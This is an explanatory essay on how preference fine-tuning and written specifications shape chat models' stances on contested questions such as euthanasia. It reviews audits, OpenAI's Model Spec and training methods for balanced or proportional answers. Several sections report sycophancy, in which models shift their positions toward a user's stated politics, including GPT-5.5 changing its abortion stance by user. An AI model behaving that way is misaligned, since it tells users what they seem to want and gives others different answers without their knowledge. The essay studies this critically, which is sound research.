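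A slight preference among raters for agreement can make a model agree with users most of the time. Suppose a prompt begins with the user's opinion of euthanasia, and raters compare two equally good answers, one that shares the opinion and one that doesn't. If they pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time, a reward model learns to score agreement 0.20 points higher. With a beta of 0.1, and if both answers were equally likely before fine-tuning, the optimal model then agrees with the user 88% of the time.

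This kind of change is easy to miss. If half of the users favour euthanasia and half oppose it, the model still supports euthanasia in half of its answers. The preferred answers in the training data are also evenly divided, so the average value gap is zero. Counting stances in the data would not reveal what the model had learned, and nor would asking the finished model a question without context.

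Preference comparisons are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Perez and colleagues found evidence that RLHF can increase it, but *Framing the Narrative* also cites work by Wei and colleagues in which it increased with model size and instruction tuning. In Olmo 3 7B, most of the sycophancy on opinion questions was already present after SFT.

Current models still adapt to the user on political questions. In the biography test, describing the user as liberal rather than conservative shifted the answers of six open models by 0.83 to 1.48 points on the five-point scale. The shift was smaller in Claude Haiku 5.5 (0.61) and GPT-6 Luna (0.68). Race, gender, age and education had much weaker effects. The political shift grew from 1.11 points in Gemma 2 to 1.47 in the same-sized Gemma 3, so newer releases don't necessarily adapt less.

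A model's stance can change with a user's wording even when the user doesn't state their politics. The researchers also asked matched questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open models and 4.2% for three closed ones. This isn't purely sycophancy, since such terms can carry different assumptions about the people they describe, and a model may be responding to those.

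Studies disagree about which users models accommodate more. According to Timoneda, earlier work by Törnberg and Schimmel found more accommodation of conservatives. *Framing the Narrative* found that six of eight models moved further from their answers to a neutral user when the user was liberal than when the user was conservative. The result may depend on the reference point, because a model that treats an anonymous questioner as mildly liberal would change its answers little for a user identified as liberal.

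The facts a model selects may also vary with the user. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, repeating the requests with descriptions of 100 different users. The average similarity between answers for different users ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, where 1 means identical. Grok 4 was the most consistent model, which contrasts with the later Grok's answers to climate sceptics. But the users described in *ConsistencyAI* differed in traits such as age and occupation and had not stated a political opinion.

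Adapting to a user is sometimes acceptable. A model that argues the conservative case on request, for example, shows steerable pluralism. But the users in these tests had only mentioned their views or described themselves, and they could not have known that someone else would get a different answer.

### What outside audits can't separate

None of these audits shows how much of the behaviour comes from preference fine-tuning, because system prompts, classifiers and filters also shape deployed systems. Timoneda ran the Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek models locally, so Gemma's refusals and DeepSeek's changes of stance came from the models themselves and not from a filter on a developer's server, though any training stage could have produced them. GPT-5.5, Claude and Grok ran on their developers' servers, so filters there could have affected their responses.

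The form of a refusal can offer another clue to its source. Dai and colleagues found that DeepSeek, and sometimes GPT-5, returned an error code instead of a written reply, which suggests a separate filter. When they tested OpenAI's moderation service on its own, it flagged 2.4% of the articles, mostly for violence, including a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. A written refusal is harder to trace because the user would see the same words whether the model had learned it from raters' comparisons or example answers, was following a hidden instruction, or was resolving a conflict between its developer's written rules.

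## What the findings mean for specifying values

Suppose a rater compares an answer in favour of euthanasia with one that surveys the arguments, and picks the survey. The comparison records the choice but not the reason for it. The rater may want chat models to stay neutral, may oppose euthanasia, or may just have found the survey better written. Training on the comparison makes the model more likely to survey the arguments whatever the rater's reason was, but the choice supports making neutrality the rule only if the rater wanted neutrality.

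Comparisons also don't show what a developer should do when raters disagree. If 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer in favour of euthanasia to one against, the developer could train the model to support euthanasia every time, to support it in 60% of answers, or to present both sides. At common settings, standard training can turn that 60% majority into support in almost every answer, even if the developer never chose that result. Soft Preference Learning and MaxMin-RLHF would produce other results from the same data, but the developer would have to choose to use them.

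### Five possible targets

In a hypothetical country, 60% of adults think euthanasia should be legal, 30% think it should not and 10% are undecided. If 100 of them ask a chat model whether it should be legal, the answers they get depend on the developer's target.

| Target | What the 100 users receive |
|---|---|
| One fixed view | The same verdict every time |
| Balance within an answer | The main arguments on each side, every time |
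| Proportional answers | 60 answers in favour, 30 against and 10 undecided |
| A perspective on request | An answer from the viewpoint the user names, if the user names one |
| Abstention | A refusal to discuss the question |

The best argument for giving a model a fixed view is that people can hold the developer accountable for it. Everyone gets the same answer, so critics can examine the reasoning and ask the company to defend it. Most people also want a fixed view on moral questions that are no longer in dispute, such as whether slavery is wrong. But on euthanasia, one company would be taking sides in a current dispute before a very large audience, and if its view is mistaken, the model would repeat the mistake in every conversation about it.

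A balanced answer gives users the arguments they need to reach their own verdict. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, people on both political sides approved of balanced answers almost as much as of answers that took their own side. But someone still has to choose which arguments to include and how much space to give them, and those choices can favour one side even if the answer never states a position.

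Answers given in proportion to how many people hold each view keep a widely used model from crowding out minority views, and researchers need them to simulate surveys with a model. But for individual users, chance decides which answer they get. If 30 people receive an answer against euthanasia and 60 receive the opposite, the 30 don't know about the other answer, and nothing in their question explains the difference.

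Answering from a requested perspective respects the user's purpose, such as preparing one side of a debate. But many users name no perspective, so the specification also needs a default for how to answer them.

Abstention keeps the developer's opinions and the model's errors out of the dispute. But it also withholds arguments and facts the user could have used, such as how existing euthanasia laws work. It is also hard to apply evenly, since some systems in Timoneda's audit took positions much more often with some kinds of user than with others.

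#### Public opinion and the right answer

A more basic objection to proportional answers is that a view's popularity doesn't make it right. In a country where most people opposed letting women vote, a model that matched public opinion would have opposed it in most of its answers. Training the model to match opinion more accurately would not have improved its moral judgement.

Defenders of having a model assert each view as often as people hold it can argue that nobody can prove which answer to a contested question is right, so a developer that departs from public opinion only substitutes its own. This is a good argument against imposing the developer's opinion, but it doesn't show that the model should assert views in proportion to their popularity. The model could instead report how opinion is divided, without claiming that the majority is right.

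Aiming for the middle doesn't avoid the problem either. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position. They suggest developers could instead aim for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly selected people who deliberate before recommending a policy. An assembly can also be wrong, but its members will at least have heard the evidence and opposing arguments.

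For a general assistant, the easiest policy to defend seems to be giving balanced answers by default and presenting particular perspectives on request. Simulated surveys call for answers in proportion to how common each view is in the population, while a fixed view is appropriate for questions that reasonable people no longer dispute. People disagree about which questions those are, so developers have to decide for themselves and should publish their decisions.

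### What developers have written down

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave and gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override root rules, and only OpenAI can override system rules. Developers and users can override most other defaults with an explicit instruction, and hints in the context can also override the weakest rules, called guidelines. OpenAI uses politics to explain why it needs defaults. A model that discusses politics has to balance neutrality with helping the user explore ideas, and its behaviour would be less predictable if it had to work out that balance each time.

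*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the rules from an earlier version of the Model Spec that apply most directly to contested questions. The model should take an objective point of view and should present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Both are user-level rules, so only an explicit instruction can override them. A guideline adds that no topic is off limits except those the safety rules restrict. Together these rules come close to a policy in which the model is balanced by default, presents particular perspectives on request, and does not normally abstain.

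OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Objectivity remains a strong default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

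This last rule prohibits the behaviour that Timoneda found in GPT-5.5 a month earlier. The model's position on abortion shifted with the user's politics, even though no user had asked for a partisan answer. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. He also quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against models that privately decide what a person "really" wants or what future society should choose, because this undermines human agency. The passage is about following instructions in general, but its reasoning also counts against a model that presses one view of euthanasia on everyone.

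Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as emphasising character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. On contested questions, outsiders can check an answer against a rule such as "present perspectives from any point on the spectrum" more easily than against a description of good character. But a model that has learned to be fair-minded may cope better with a dispute that no rule covers. Anthropic also uses a public system prompt to ask Claude to be even-handed on politics.

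### Testing a specification for gaps

A specification can guide training only if its rules are clear and compatible. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that are unclear or conflict. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three models write user requests that set the two values against each other. The models also wrote versions in which the user already leaned towards one value. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios. In one, a user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

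Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the scenarios. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and placed each model's response on it. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each of the two values and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. If six models scored 1 and six scored 5, for example, the standard deviation would be 2, above the threshold of 1.5 for high disagreement.

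In a subset of about 300,000 varied scenarios, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 divided most of the models. The four companies may want different behaviour, so this disagreement doesn't reveal a fault in any one specification. The researchers therefore also examined five OpenAI models, which the company trains to follow the same Spec. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether each response complied. The table shows how often responses failed, including cases the judges found ambiguous.

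| Scenarios | At least one model failed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

If five models respond in very different ways and none follows all the rules, the rules may be impossible to satisfy together. The researchers found this in, for example, requests for information that could be used for either research or harm. Helping broke the safety rules, and refusing broke the rule to assume that users have good intentions.

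In a finer sorting by level of disagreement, all five models failed in 0.7% of the low-disagreement scenarios and 9.7% of those with the highest disagreement. At least one model therefore gave an acceptable response in about 90% of the most divisive scenarios, so outright contradictions between rules probably explain only a small part of the disagreement. The rest must come from models that broke the rules or from rules loose enough to allow very different responses.

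The judges also disagreed with each other. Any two gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of 5,000 responses, and overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a home-schooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided it. OpenAI's o3 accepted the response because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because it left out established theories.

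The rules on contested questions are hard to apply. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one response stressed fairness and another the market. Both broke the rule on objectivity, although each was reasonable on its own terms. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a truly neutral position always exists in such cases.

In the other example, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The researchers see a conflict between factual accuracy and the rule about presenting any point on the spectrum of opinion, because vaccines have become politically controversial. But controversy alone doesn't turn a question of fact into a question of values. The example does show that OpenAI could state more clearly in the Spec whether the rule covers persuasive essays for claims that the evidence contradicts.

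Because the researchers paired values at random, their percentages don't measure how often ordinary users encounter such conflicts. They also tested the 2025 rules, so the results may not hold for the revised Spec.

### Training towards a stated target

#### Political consistency training

Phan and colleagues define political bias as inconsistency in how a model treats the two sides of a dispute. GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms when they asked it to criticise Christianity, but when they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and offered a narrower critique. Their test asks the model to argue for and against each subject in 50 opposed pairs, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights.

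The researchers give the answers two scores, one for whether the tone and framing are symmetrical across the pair and one for how directly the model helps. A model could do well on only one of these, by hedging about everything or by enthusiastically arguing any position but using more manipulative rhetoric for one side. The researchers call the second score "helpfulness consistency", but it is an average over individual answers, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other could score the same as one that half-helped both.

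To train a model on tone, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. Gemini then scored the model's own answers from 1 to 5 according to where they fell between these two anchors, with the midpoint earning the most. The reward for these prompts was

reward = balance reward × helpfulness reward

Because the reward on these prompts is balance multiplied by helpfulness, a perfectly balanced answer gets little or no reward if it is evasive. On other prompts, the reward was based on helpfulness alone. The researchers trained Qwen3 14B on about 500 prompts of each kind, then evaluated it with GPT-5.5 as the judge. They also used an even-handedness benchmark from Anthropic researchers, which tests whether a model treats comparable requests from opposing sides alike.

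| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry of tone | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals | 4% | 0% |

Adding Anthropic's public system prompt to Claude Opus 4.7 raised its symmetry of tone from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%, so prompting alone did not improve both. Refusals were already rare in Qwen, so most of its improvement must have come from the content of its answers.

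The training mainly serves the target of giving a perspective on request, because it teaches the model to argue either side equally well. The anchors also push the model towards a balanced tone. But every test prompt asks for a particular side, so the scores don't show how the model would answer if someone simply asked whether euthanasia should be legal.

A separate test suggests that the model kept much of its political lean. The researchers had it choose between pairs of American policy proposals and placed it on a scale where Joe Biden scored −9.4 and Donald Trump +9.7. Training moved the model's score from −8.1 to −5.0. A model can therefore treat requests from both sides almost equally and still favour one side's policies when forced to choose.

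The fairness of symmetry also depends on the pairs and anchors that define it. The researchers paired Black Lives Matter with All Lives Matter, and someone who thinks the two deserve different treatment would object to training a model to treat them alike. If Gemini wrote a mild left-leaning anchor and an extreme right-leaning one, the midpoint would lie right of centre and the model would learn to treat it as balanced. Phan and colleagues checked the anchors for such asymmetry but acknowledge that people did not write or label them. Their topics come from American and Western politics. Each test is a single exchange, so it can't detect a model that shifts towards the user's views over a conversation.

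#### Tuning on human answer distributions

Training a model on the share of people who give each answer aims directly at the proportional target. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B and about 1,500 questions from OpinionQA. If 54% of people chose option A, training pushed the model to give A a probability of 54%, rather than exaggerating the majority as RLHF and DPO do.

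On questions the model had not seen, the average distance between its answers and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.13 after training. But a single temperature adjustment reduced the distance to 0.17 without any training. More than half of the improvement could therefore come from making the model less certain on every question, which requires no knowledge of what people think about a particular issue.

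The same caution applies to generalisation between topics. Jo trained a separate version on each of eight topics, including religion, gender and the environment, and tested each version on the other topics. Training on one topic almost always brought answers on another closer to people's. The gains were largest between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions, which suggests that the models learned something about the opinions themselves. But Jo did not compare these results with a temperature adjustment, so flatter probabilities may explain some of them.

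Training on the opinion survey may not have changed what users would read. Jo sampled 100 written answers to each of eight open questions, including one on the death penalty and one on universal healthcare, and saw no difference after the training. This was an informal reading of one very small model's answers, but it suggests that a model can match public opinion on multiple-choice questions while its written stances stay the same.

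Training also had side effects that were hard to predict. The opinion-tuned model became less accurate on most of the general-knowledge topics Jo reported. Another version, trained on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, became more accurate on general knowledge but cut off about one story in three and told jokes without punchlines.

#### Demographic Pluralism

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, estimate a population's answers without changing the model's weights or using survey responses. For a question about euthanasia in a given country, their method works as follows:

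1. A model chooses which characteristics matter for the question, such as religion or education, in addition to age and gender.
2. The method combines these into groups, such as religious women over 60, and a model removes implausible combinations.
3. A model writes a persona for each group and several different perspectives that people in the group might hold.
4. A model predicts the answer to the question from each perspective, and the method averages the predictions within each group and then across groups.

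The researchers tested this with four models on 28,763 combinations of country and question. The error was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on text from different communities. In a comparison with real survey data on individual groups, the average error was 0.267 when the method generated several perspectives per group and 0.381 when it generated only one.

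The method can weight groups by their share of the population, but it estimates that share by multiplying separate percentages. If 20% of adults are under 30 and 60% are religious, it puts the share who are both at 12%, even if few young people are religious. Giving every group equal weight was slightly more accurate overall. For Qwen2.5 7B, for example, the error was 0.268 with equal weights and 0.275 with population weights. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for groups with larger weights, which helps explain the difference. They warn that equal weighting is not a general rule of fairness. It counts a group that makes up 1% of the population as much as one that makes up 20%, which would be hard to defend as a way of representing a country.

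Estimates made without survey data were more accurate than fine-tuning on survey data for three of the four models and less accurate for the fourth. Even so, Wu and colleagues say their estimates should not replace surveys or consultation with the people affected. The personas may reproduce stereotypes, and the step that removes implausible groups may remove real minorities.

The method also serves the proportional target, but only by predicting how people in a country would answer a multiple-choice question. It does not change the chat model's own answers. A developer could use the forecast to tell users roughly how divided a country is, or sample answers from it. Wu and colleagues tested neither use, and they did not measure whether people in each group would recognise the generated perspectives as their own.

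### What a model's values are evidence of

If it is difficult to train a model towards a chosen target, it is also difficult to infer from a model's stances what anyone wanted. If outsiders find that a model supports euthanasia in 98.3% of its answers, the rule for the optimal model under RLHF and DPO allows very different explanations for that figure.

| Raters who prefer support | Beta | Support before preference fine-tuning |
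|---|---|---|
| 98.3% | 1 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 50% |
| 52% | 0.02 | 50% |
| 50% | Any value | 98.3% |

Someone who sees only the finished model can't tell whether the raters were almost unanimous or evenly split. In real training, the model's stance may also come from a preference the reward model inherited from its pretrained model, or from SFT data that copied the stances of another company's chat model.

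A model's stances are weak evidence of what the public wants, since the raters used in fine-tuning are not a representative sample. On a question such as euthanasia, an opinion survey is much better evidence.

It is also hard to tell whether a written specification matches what people want. OpenAI tested its Model Spec by asking people to rank four possible answers to each prompt, then having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. OpenAI notes that the Spec is underspecified, so the result depends on which model does the ranking. The ranking model had also been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Its agreement with the participants could therefore mean that the Spec reflects their preferences, or that the model had already learned similar ones.

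A published specification is better evidence of a developer's intentions than a model's behaviour is, although a company may not disclose all its aims. When the two conflict, as with GPT-5.5's shifting position on abortion, either training did not fully achieve the stated aim or the company gave other aims priority.

A model's stances can still be evidence about its raters if everything else is held constant. Ali and colleagues trained models that differed only in whose ratings they used, so they could attribute the differences of a few percentage points to the raters. Outsiders could draw similar conclusions about deployed models if developers published the checkpoint from before preference fine-tuning, the value of beta, the raters' instructions and how the raters split on contested questions.
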